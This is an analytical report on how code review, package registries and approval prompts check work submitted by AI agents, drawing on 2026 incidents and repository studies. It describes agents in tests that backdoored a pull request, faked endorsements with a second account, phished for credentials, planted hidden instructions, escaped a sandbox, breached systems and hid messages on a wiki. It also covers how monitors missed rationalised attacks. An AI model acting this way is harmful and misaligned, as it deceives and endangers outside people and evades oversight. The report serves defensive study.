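# Checks on AI output at the point of acceptance in code, transactions and publication

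## What an acceptance check is and where it sits

An acceptance check is any test or review that work must pass before the person or institution receiving it lets it take effect. Editors, banks and software projects ran such checks long before AI. The checks now also have to handle work from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. These systems send code, payments, papers and court filings to people who had no part in building the agents. The acceptance point is the step at which the receiver lets the work take effect, such as a merge, a payment or a publication. The acceptor is the person or body that decides at that step and bears the consequences.

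### One change, from agent to user

Suppose a programmer on an open-source project notices that its library prints the wrong date in leap years, and asks Copilot, the coding agent of the code-hosting site GitHub, to fix it. The agent edits the code on a separate branch, leaving the main code unchanged, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. The change takes effect when someone with authority merges it into the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how the site gathers the changed lines, the discussion and the results of automated checks in one place for reviewers.

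Running the project's automated tests on the fix means running agent-written code on machines that may hold the project's passwords and access tokens, so the test run is already an acceptance point. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor here, and by default the tests don't run until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this wait if they prefer quick feedback and accept the risk.

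A maintainer, who has authority to merge changes into the project, then reads the fix and decides whether to merge it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can also require passing tests and a set number of approving reviews before a merge, and can cancel an approval if the code changes afterward. GitHub does not count approval from the programmer who asked Copilot for the fix toward the requirement, so someone else has to review it. But a project must turn on required reviews and tests, and its administrators can bypass them unless it also turns that off.

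After the merge, the leap-year fix is in the project's code, but no user has it yet. A maintainer still has to publish a new version to a package registry, a public store from which programmers install software components, such as RubyGems for Ruby or npm for JavaScript. Publication is an acceptance point, and so is installation, when other programmers or their update tools add the new version to their own products. Most of those programmers have never seen the pull request and rely on the maintainer having read it, much as the maintainer may have relied on the tests.

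### Checks by the producer and checks by the acceptor

The producer of an agent, meaning the company that builds or runs it, can apply its own checks by training the model to refuse harmful tasks, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring the agent at work and limiting its permissions. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* gives examples of such limits: Copilot can push code only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", and it ignores comments from people who lack write permission. The project that receives the code controls its own required reviews and tests, which apply in addition to these limits.

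It matters who can turn a check off. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents with the developers' misuse filters deliberately turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent sent a malicious pull request to a real open-source project, where a human maintainer refused it. The refusal did not depend on whether the filters were on.

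This independence leaves the acceptor knowing much less than the producer. A producer can read the agent's instructions and its log of actions, while a journal or a shop sees only what it receives. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and classifies 23 of them as fully closed at the product level. It also notes that a browser agent acts on websites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer, and so no way to negotiate or verify terms.

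Often the acceptor does not know that an AI is involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default for 21 of the 30 agents. Six agents identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from.

AI-written code is not labelled much better. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for commits (saved sets of changes) that showed traces of an agent. In records up to late 2025, they found 850,157 commits from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for the agent's own account found only 28,154 of these, or 3.3%. Nearly all the others had a line in the commit message that revealed the agent's involvement, so an attentive maintainer could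 have known. Some tools leave fewer traces. In an earlier snapshot, from December 2024, settings files for the code editor Cursor appeared in 28,909 projects, but the search attributed no commits to Cursor.

Projects can ask contributors to say when they used AI. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora (2026) studied the AI policies of popular open-source projects and found that 48.8% require disclosure. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) covers eight mainstream scientific Python projects, all of which request disclosure. In the median project, 4.56% of 2026 pull requests included a disclosure. Actual AI use could be slightly higher or many times higher, and it can't be determined from the records. An acceptor is probably safest assuming that any submission may come from an agent and choosing checks that work whether or not it does.

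### Four choices

Every acceptor has to settle who may submit, what to examine, who or what decides, and whether the effect can be undone. Often nobody chooses these deliberately, and the software's default settings apply.

| Choice | Code change | Payment | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Anyone with an account, or only known contributors | The account holder, or an agent the holder has authorised | Any author, or only authors whom an established author endorses |
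| What to examine | Changed lines and test results | Amount, recipient, signs of fraud | Argument, data, references |
| Who or what decides | A maintainer, sometimes with an AI reviewer | The account holder at checkout, then the bank's software | An editor advised by referees, or a moderator |
| Can the effect be undone | A maintainer can revert the merge; installed copies stay until users update | Sometimes, through a refund or a reversal by the card issuer | A journal can retract; copies and citations stay in circulation |

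An admission rule limits who may submit, or how much. It is attractive because the acceptor applies it before anyone looks at the content, so it takes hardly any reading time. Hora found that 14.9% of the policies studied forbid AI in code contributions, while 83.3% permit or encourage it, and that common defences against low-quality AI submissions include banning users and disallowing fully autonomous agents. A ban on agents catches only those that reveal themselves. A cap on submissions per account applies regardless of who or what wrote them, although an agent can evade it if it can open new accounts.

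Choosing what to examine is harder than the table suggests, because the evidence of harm may lie outside the thing submitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then shows an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or deny sending that file to the auditor. The auditor is on the approved recipient list and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who examines only the request has no reason to refuse it. Automated tests have a similar problem. On GitHub, a required test counts as satisfied if its result is "skipped" or "neutral", so a change can meet the requirement without the test having run.

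A person no longer has to make the decision to accept. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let its AI reviewer give an approval that counts toward the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Whether a person approves a purchase at checkout depends largely on the product. ChatGPT Agent asked its user for approval at checkout when Staufer and colleagues examined it, whereas Comet, the browser agent from the search company Perplexity, continued without asking once the user had started it.

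The ability to undo a change after accepting it is easy to overrate. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* explains that a project can revert a pull request after merging it. Reverting restores the project's code, but it can't take back a password that the merged code has already sent to a stranger.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when the acceptor lets through output that should have been refused, and a false refusal occurs when the acceptor refuses output that should have been let through. An acceptor can eliminate false acceptances by refusing everything, or false refusals by accepting everything. A figure for false acceptances therefore means little unless the figure for false refusals is reported with it.

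Reducing false acceptances tends to increase false refusals. If a reviewer gives each submission a suspicion score s and refuses any that score above a threshold t, the false acceptance rate is P(s ≤ t | harmful), the share of harmful submissions that pass, and the false refusal rate is P(s > t | harmless), the share of harmless submissions refused. Lowering t reduces the false acceptance rate but can only raise the false refusal rate or leave it unchanged. Some value of t would bring both rates to zero if every harmful submission scored higher than every harmless one, but a clumsy honest fix can look more suspicious than a careful attack. When harmful submissions are rare, even a small false refusal rate can mean that most refused submissions are harmless.

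Better information can partly solve this problem by making harmful work easier to distinguish from harmless work. Hossain and colleagues tested four screens for deciding on agents' requests, with twenty people using each. With a conventional short prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 harmful requests and refused 10 of 120 legitimate ones. With the fullest screen, which quoted the user's original restriction and stated the action's overall effect, they approved 29 harmful requests and refused 17 legitimate ones. Total errors fell from 76 to 46, so participants distinguished the two kinds of request better, though they also became somewhat warier. They took longer too, with a median of 33.2 seconds per decision against 16.3. For a maintainer with a long queue, the extra time could matter more than the seven extra refusals.

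### Review before effect and acceptance by default

Some acceptors use acceptance by default, which means that submissions take effect at once, with no prior decision, and are removed later if found harmful. The package registry npm long worked this way, and direct publishing there still makes a new version available to everyone immediately. In May 2026, npm added an alternative called staged publishing. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a staged version waits in a queue and nobody can install it until a human maintainer of the package approves it. npm requires two-factor authentication for that approval, so the maintainer has to give a second proof of identity.

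Accepting by default is reasonable because most new versions are harmless, and holding each one for review delays every useful fix, including security fixes. The harm from a bad version depends on how fast someone notices it and how much of the damage its removal can repair. If a package gets 1,000 installations an hour and the registry pulls a harmful version after three hours, 3,000 installations have already happened. Because a package can run code while it installs, the removal comes too late to protect those users.

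Staged publishing protects against less than its description might suggest, because the package's own maintainer approves each release. It helps when an intruder takes over a project's automated build system and tries to publish from there, but not when an agent or a person publishes a harmful package from their own account, since they can approve it themselves. Projects also have to opt in. InfoQ (2026) reported that a security researcher urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn the feature on that day. Developers replied that it helps only "if maintainers actually use it", and one asked whether npm should enforce it by default.

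### What kinds of evidence there are

Incident reports are the best proof that something can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because nobody knows how many harmful submissions reached acceptors in the same period. AISI counted its own 122 test runs and still wrote that it "cannot yet say how likely" such behaviour is elsewhere. A maintainer who closes a suspicious pull request seldom reports it, and nobody reports a harmful change that was merged unnoticed.

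Repository records include the total number of pull requests, often a very large one, but they show only traces of review, not whether anyone paid attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61.4%. A maintainer may well have read some of those carefully and merged them without commenting. It is just as easy to mistake an AI review for a human one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 220 of 283 agent pull requests in the crewAI project had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that a crew of AI agents had done the review. In 162 of them, it was the only comment from anyone other than the author. A researcher who counts comments by account would record all 220 as reviewed by a human.

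In an experiment, the researcher knows which submissions are harmful and can count both kinds of error, which is not possible with incidents or records. But the task is artificial. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 unpaid volunteers each made twelve decisions about a fixed set of invented scenarios, and half of the requests were malicious. A bank clerk or a maintainer may see hundreds of harmless requests between two bad ones, and faces real consequences for being slow. People who know that something is wrong half the time probably look harder, which would make the measured rate of false acceptance too low for ordinary work. On the other hand, the volunteers did not know the invented company whose invoices they were checking, whereas professionals know their own projects.

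Calculation can cover cases too rare to observe, but its results are only as good as its assumptions. If two reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If both tend to skim the same long generated file, the second reviewer adds almost nothing, but the calculated rate is still one in a hundred.

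## Incidents in which harmful acts by agents reached an acceptance point

### The myNetwork pull request

The malicious pull request from AISI's July 2026 tests went to myNetwork, an open-source project on GitHub whose developer had no connection with AISI. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. AISI had placed the agent in a cyber range, a simulated company network, and asked it to find a protected piece of data there.

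AISI left the agents with open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to test the models' full capabilities. It did not instruct the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat every workable solution as forbidden. AISI thinks a nearly impossible task makes a model more likely to try strange methods, but it saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

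The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the agent reached myNetwork. The agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and wrongly concluded that changing this developer's software would give it control of a machine in the range. It then spent 34 hours trying to get the change merged. The pull request contained a working bug fix and malicious code.

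Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, raised the alarm by warning the maintainer in the public discussion. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on reporting by Reuters, gives his version of events. The agent altered the code, replied that the harmful part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to merge. It then used a second account to post as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and thought it would be helpful.

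Demir did not know that he was arguing with software, and the replies from both accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and found, with Claude's help, that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

Demir was outnumbered two to one in the discussion, and an acceptor who went by the number of endorsements might well have merged the code. Demir ran the code, which gave him evidence that didn't depend on how many accounts endorsed it. But the agent could still replace the code, and The Hacker News counted three successive versions of the malicious part, each posted after someone had challenged the one before. Testing one version reveals little about the next, so it helps if a project has turned on GitHub's option to cancel an approval when the code changes.

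Automated tests would have been a weaker check here, because the agent had written the malicious part to stay inactive while they ran. Red Sky Alliance, a security group, says the reviewer had the chance to catch the code only because GitHub holds automated checks on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them. This seems to give the rule too much credit. The rule protects the machines that run the tests, but a maintainer had to decide on the merge anyway, unless the project had set changes to merge automatically once they passed.

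GitHub's admission rules slowed the agent down but did not keep it out. It failed a sign-up check at first and later got past it. When GitHub suspended one account over malicious repositories, the agent filed an appeal. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and that later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. A cap on submissions per account assumes that each account represents one contributor, which was not true here.

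Some of the agent's other efforts would have bypassed the maintainer's judgment. According to SC Media, it emailed malicious downloads to two developers to try to get GitHub login details and merge the pull request itself. It also left hidden instructions for an AI coding assistant in another of the developer's projects, which Demir discovered while investigating the first. If the agent had obtained the maintainer's login, GitHub would have treated the merge as authorised, but a required approval from a second person could still have stopped it.

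AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and rested on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. That fairly describes the myNetwork case. Nobody had asked Demir to review anything, and he could do so only because the code and the discussion were public. Outsiders have no such access to a company's private repository or a bank's payment queue. The maintainer might have refused the change without Demir's warning, but that is impossible to know.

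AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed the 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. AISI says most of the actions belong to one connected line of activity, and later agents picked up accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

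### Whether an objection could have stopped the agent

Demir and the maintainer told the agent, in effect, that it was dealing with real people who did not want its code. Two investigations published in October 2026 suggest that such objections make little difference once an attack has begun.

Agents on long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the outside world's responses, so that nothing could reach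 real people.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, with about four or more additions it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

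The other investigation is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news summary of it, reports replays of the same run from different points. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. From the middle or later part of the attack, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was engaging real developers.

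Anthropic's drop from 83% to 13% came from intervening before the attack began, whereas AISI found no effect from 16 additions made when the model was about to submit the code. Timing probably explains the difference, although the kind of edit differed too. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" builds up. An acceptor always meets the agent late, after it has chosen a target and prepared a submission, and information about real people had the least effect at that stage. In Anthropic's account of the original run, the agent was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its text budget. Closing the pull request protected myNetwork because GitHub enforced the decision regardless of what the agent wrote next.

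Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's justifications. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository held a settings file for Claude, although a human who uses AI coding tools would have the same file. They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed pointed toward the maintainer being simulated. They call this motivated reasoning but warn that they lack the training information needed to confirm the cause.

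Reasoning of this kind can mislead a monitor on the producer's side. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterward, would likely have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident at Anthropic because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5, its general-release model, would have flagged the myNetwork attack immediately had they been on. An acceptor has neither those safeguards nor access to the agent's reasoning. Seeing only the submission is usually a disadvantage, but it meant that Demir was not exposed to the agent's argument that the maintainer was imaginary.

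The AISI researchers built 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether myNetwork was an isolated incident, and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

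Newer Anthropic models may have improved less than their low figures suggest, because they more often recognised that the exercise was a test of their conduct. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of samples its reasoning stated that the responses it received were fabricated. Even so, six of eight models from two companies attempted the attack at least once.

The reasons agents stopped are especially useful to an acceptor. When Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra gave up, the reasoning mostly concerned harm or the limits of the task, while for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it mostly concerned practical obstacles. Mythos 5 once abandoned its plan because it could not get an email account or pass GitHub's sign-up check, so an ordinary admission rule stopped an attack that the model showed no sign of rejecting on principle. This happened in a simulation, and the agent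 in the real incident did get past the sign-up check. Such obstacles reduce the number of attacks but are not reliable on their own.

### The RubyGems flood

RubyGems accepts packages by default, so those that arrived in May 2026 became public without a maintainer's review, and the first check came after publication. On 11 May, software from the security company Mend.io, which watches registries for suspicious behaviour, flagged more than 120 new packages. According to Mend.io's account, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, Maciej Mensfeld, who works there and belongs to the RubyGems security team, removed them as soon as he and his colleagues had confirmed that they were malicious.

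Mensfeld then looked into how the attacker had published so many packages so quickly and found a flaw in how the registry handled accounts. He wrote a fix, but before it went live the attacker used the flaw to open thousands of accounts and publish far more packages. In response, RubyGems closed sign-ups to everyone.

IsDown's *Temporarily disabling new user registrations* (2026) preserves status messages from the RubyGems registry. On 12 May, RubyGems announced that it was disabling new sign-ups. The next day it reported that the activity that prompted this had stopped, and that it had removed the accounts responsible and withdrawn more than 500 packages. It kept sign-ups closed while it added network protection and stricter limits on new accounts, then reopened them on 16 May. Existing users could install and publish packages throughout.

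Closing sign-ups was a crude rule that shut out every honest newcomer for about four days. But it required no judgment about individual packages when nobody could have read them all. It also let established projects keep publishing security fixes, which a freeze on all new packages would have delayed.

Published counts of the packages range from 120 to tens of thousands, mostly because they count different things:

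- Mend.io's figure of more than 120 covers the first batch on 11 May.
- Socket, another security company, described a cluster of more than 150 packages that stored data copied from British council websites.
- RubyGems' figure of more than 500 is the number it had withdrawn by 13 May.
- The researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx counted more than 2,000 submissions on 11 and 12 May.
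- Mend.io later wrote of "tens of thousands" of packages.

The first four figures can all be true, although the researchers' count differs from the number RubyGems reported withdrawing. Mend.io's last figure is harder to reconcile with the others. It may include many empty placeholder packages, which Mend.io says were part of the flood, but the company gives no breakdown. The figure of 2,000 seems the best guide to the scale, since the researchers worked directly from the packages.

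For four months this looked like an ordinary, if puzzling, spam attack. In September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx attributed it to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) sets out their evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. That alone would prove little, because anyone could have used the label. The researchers' comparison with agents they had earlier found on a German wiki is more persuasive. Packages published in June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that those agents had used heavily. The argument depends on the researchers having identified the wiki agents correctly.

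Neither RubyGems nor OpenAI, the two organisations that could confirm the attribution, had done so by mid-September. Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack* reports that RubyGems said it could not establish the attribution from its own evidence. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI was looking into the claim. RubyGems has confirmed the flood, the removals and the closure of sign-ups, but the publisher's identity remains the researchers' inference, though a reasonably strong one.

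The flood does not seem to have harmed people who install Ruby packages. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported in May that the target appeared to be RubyGems itself. Some packages contained code that looked for other users' publishing keys, but RubyGems found no evidence that these attempts succeeded. The packages' publishers, who may have been agents, mostly wanted to collect web pages. Adlam explains that RubyDoc, a separate service, ran code from the packages while building their documentation. The code fetched public information from the websites of three London councils, and the results went back to the registry inside new packages.

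This means the packages took effect without anyone choosing to install them. RubyDoc was also an acceptor, and it automatically accepted whatever RubyGems had published. It ran the code in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, but the container had internet access, which was all the code needed. Demir also ran untrusted code in isolation, but to find out what it would do before anyone relied on it. RubyDoc's isolation limited the damage to its own machine, but nobody examined the result.

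Publishing continued after the removal. The researchers counted five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June, after sign-ups had reopened with tighter limits. Those numbers are far below 2,000. The limits may have worked, or the agents may have had less use for the registry by then.

### DSEwiki and other places that take anything

The German wiki was DSEwiki, an old site where contributions appear immediately, without any check. In May 2026, agents that the researchers attribute to OpenAI used it as a message board. The agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, and they posted thousands of messages asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions.

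Checking each post might not have achieved much, since one agent asking another for a fact looks harmless. The damage to the site came from the volume of posts and their purpose. Limiting how much new contributors could post would have had a better chance of working, at least until the agents began posing as someone with authority. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes the researchers' finding that from 26 May some edits appeared under an administrator's name. One account used a name that looked identical to the administrator's on screen, which would easily have fooled a human moderator who recognised trusted colleagues by name.

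The case became public only in September. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) says it stayed secret for weeks, while Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months. On either account, those best placed to warn other site owners did not do so promptly. Other owners may have needed the warning, because Geo News' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026) reports that researchers found more than ten further websites the agents had used.

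Anthropic's models have also used sites that accept submissions by default. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 built a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, which it treated as part of a simulation. Bot Mutiny mentions another test, in which a Claude model used a public form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A tip form has to take submissions from strangers, so the useful check comes later, when an officer decides whether to act on a tip. The officer has little reason to suspect that a false tip came from a software test.

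### Damage that users had approved in advance

Acceptance points also exist on people's own computers, where an agent asks its user before deleting or overwriting something. In a study of 290 accounts of agents damaging files, user review contributed to the damage in 105 cases (36%), mostly through blanket approval, where the user allows a whole class of actions instead of deciding on each one.

Blanket approval works more like an admission rule than a review. The user decides to trust the agent before they can know which files are at risk, and then no longer examines what it does. The 105 cases therefore differ from those in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers looked at every request. A clearer screen helped those volunteers, but it can't help someone who has switched the screen off. A backup or a limit on which folders the agent can change would be more useful to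 that person.

The 36% figure describes reported damage and does not measure how often approval prompts fail. A user who sees from a prompt that the agent is about to delete the wrong folder and clicks "deny" has no damage to report. The collection would look the same if prompts prevented ten such losses for every one they let through. The other 185 accounts are not cases where review worked either, because the agent damaged files in those as well.

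### What collections of incidents leave out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, catalogues and analyses incidents. Like any such collection, its catalogue can include only incidents that someone noticed, recognised as the work of an AI and made public. The cases above show how easily an incident can fail one of these conditions.

The RubyGems incident did not meet the second condition for four months. Anyone compiling AI incidents in June 2026 would have had no reason to include it, because the registry, Mend.io and the press all either described a human attacker or left the question open. Demir did not recognise an AI either. If AISI had not been running the agent, the myNetwork pull request would probably have been recorded as another attempt by an unknown criminal. The DSEwiki incident did not meet the third condition until outsiders found the posts.

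Tests by laboratories and government institutes are likely to be overrepresented for the same reason. AISI counted 19 actions by reviewing full logs of all 122 runs. The myNetwork maintainer saw two accounts and some emails. A small shop or volunteer-run journal that received something similar from an unknown agent would have no log, and might never find out that an agent was involved.

Catalogues of reported incidents leave out suspicious pull requests that maintainers quietly closed, which makes acceptance checks look less effective than they are. They also leave out harmful changes that maintainers merged without noticing the harm, which has the opposite effect. A catalogue cannot show which group is larger, and adding more reported cases would not help.

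### Breaches in which nobody was asked to accept anything

In July 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face published a timeline that reconstructs about 17,600 actions. According to a summary of it in the newsletter tl;dr sec, the agent first escaped from OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then used other flaws to enter Hugging Face's infrastructure.

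No acceptance check could have blocked this, because the agent never submitted work for approval. It made software do things that the software's owners had never agreed to. Even if Hugging Face had required three approvals for every change to its code, the agent would not have needed any of them. The relevant defences are those that keep an agent inside its test environment and the ordinary security of the systems it might attack.

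The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal by an OpenAI agent in June belongs with this case. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Such a portal has access controls, which restrict who can see the data. An acceptance check applies to submitted work, and an agent that gets past access controls has submitted none.

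Intrusions like these do not always require great skill. In the cases Axios describes, Claude models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company. When the model could not reach the target, it found a real website with the same name and compromised that. The website's owner had no decision to make at any point, so better passwords would have done more for security than review.

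The boundary between the two routes is not always clear, because an agent may try both. The agent in the myNetwork case began with a pull request, which the maintainer could refuse, but also tried to obtain login details that would have made refusal impossible. RubyGems had an acceptance point where a check was possible, but a flaw in its account system let the flood through faster than anyone could review it. AISI's agents kept searching for other routes when one failed, so stronger review may push a persistent agent toward theft or intrusion. A project that adds reviewers therefore also needs to protect their accounts.

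The incidents differ most in whether anyone was watching when the agent acted. Monitoring software or a person detected the submissions to RubyGems and myNetwork within days. It took months for the public to hear about DSEwiki and for the Australian government to hear about the Medicare breach.

| Incident | Acceptance point | Did a check exist? | Who noticed | How long it took | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
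| myNetwork, July 2026 | Merge of a pull request | Yes, the maintainer's decision | Demir, a bystander; AISI separately noticed unusual traffic | The attempt lasted 34 hours | The maintainer refused the change; AISI found no evidence of real-world harm |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Publication of a package, then automatic documentation building | None before publication; monitoring afterward | Mend.io's monitoring software | First known package on 5 May, first alert on 11 May | More than 500 packages withdrawn; sign-ups closed until 16 May |
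| DSEwiki, May 2026 | Posting to a wiki | No | Outside researchers | Public in September | Agents turned the site into their message board |
| 290 accounts of file damage | The user's approval of an agent's action | Sometimes; often weakened by blanket approval | Mostly the affected users, by the nature of the accounts | Varied | Damaged files; user review contributed in 105 cases |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None in the agent's path | Not applicable | Hugging Face reconstructed the events | About 17,600 actions in two stages | Intrusion into the company's infrastructure |
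| Medicare portal, June 2026 | None in the agent's path | Not applicable | The Australian government learned of it in September | About three months before the government knew | Unauthorised access; direct effects minor, according to the prime minister |

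## What repository records show about the review of agents' code

GitHub keeps a public record of pull requests to public projects, merged or not, so researchers can count the uneventful submissions that incident reports leave out. Most of them start from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by coding agents that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan published in 2025.

### How researchers tell agents from people

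AIDev's 2026 release contains 932,791 pull requests. Most studies use a smaller, more detailed subset of 33,596 requests to 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity). In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count 21,799 requests from OpenAI's Codex, 4,970 from Copilot, 4,827 from Devin, 1,541 from Cursor and 459 from Claude Code. Codex accounts for almost two thirds of the sample, so it weighs heavily in any average. The sample ends on 1 August 2025, and today's agents are much more capable.

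Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, so the account name identifies them. Claude Code works through the developer's account. *AgenTag* (2026) explains that AIDev can recognise Claude Code's pull requests only by text that the agent adds, such as "Generated with Claude Code". If the developer deletes that text, the agent's work looks like the developer's own. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists other clues, including labels and branch names that begin with an agent's name.

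Text can also point to the wrong agent, because agents sometimes quote one another. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) therefore combines each agent's characteristic text with accounts that its vendor controls, and attributes 2.83 million pull requests to agents this way. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) also searches every commit, and calls a pull request "silent-agent" when only a commit identifies the agent.

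Comparisons between agents and people depend on the quality of the human sample, and some of the 6,618 pull requests in AIDev's came from bots or agents. Duma and colleagues searched for bot-like account names and mentions of AI tools, checked the matches by hand, and removed 1,044 requests, or 16% of the sample. The remaining requests presumably include agents' work that left no trace.

To separate automated reviewers from human ones, *Who Said CVE?* (2026) uses three signals: GitHub's own bot tag, the word "bot" in the username, and a list of 385 known bots. Some automated reviewers use accounts that GitHub classes as ordinary users. To find them, Duma and colleagues inspected each busy account whose name contained a word such as "automation". These methods classify accounts, so they miss an AI that posts from a real person's account.

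### How often there is a review on record

No review was recorded for 61.4% of the agents' requests. Among the 12,975 that had a recorded review, only AI reviewers took part in 58.8%, only people in 10.1%, and both in 31.1%. A person therefore took part in a recorded review of 15.9% of all the agents' requests.

A few projects have a large effect on these figures. Siddiq and colleagues report that half of the requests went to 22 projects, and that one of them, the programming language Mochi, received 8,913. Leaving out Mochi could lower the 61.4% to as little as 47%. A developer who runs an agent thousands of times on their own project has little reason to write review comments to themselves.

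Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's requests within the same projects, which is a fairer test. AIDev's human sample comes only from projects with more than 500 stars, so this comparison leaves out many smaller projects. Every figure in the table is a share of all requests, including those without a review.

| Recorded review | Agents' requests, whole sample (33,596) | Agents' requests, shared projects (9,616) | People's requests, shared projects (5,574) |
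|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, 28.9% of agents' requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of people's. Among the requests that had a review, 8.1% of agents' and 25.2% of people's were reviewed only by people. Whether agents' code gets more review than people's therefore depends on which measure is used.

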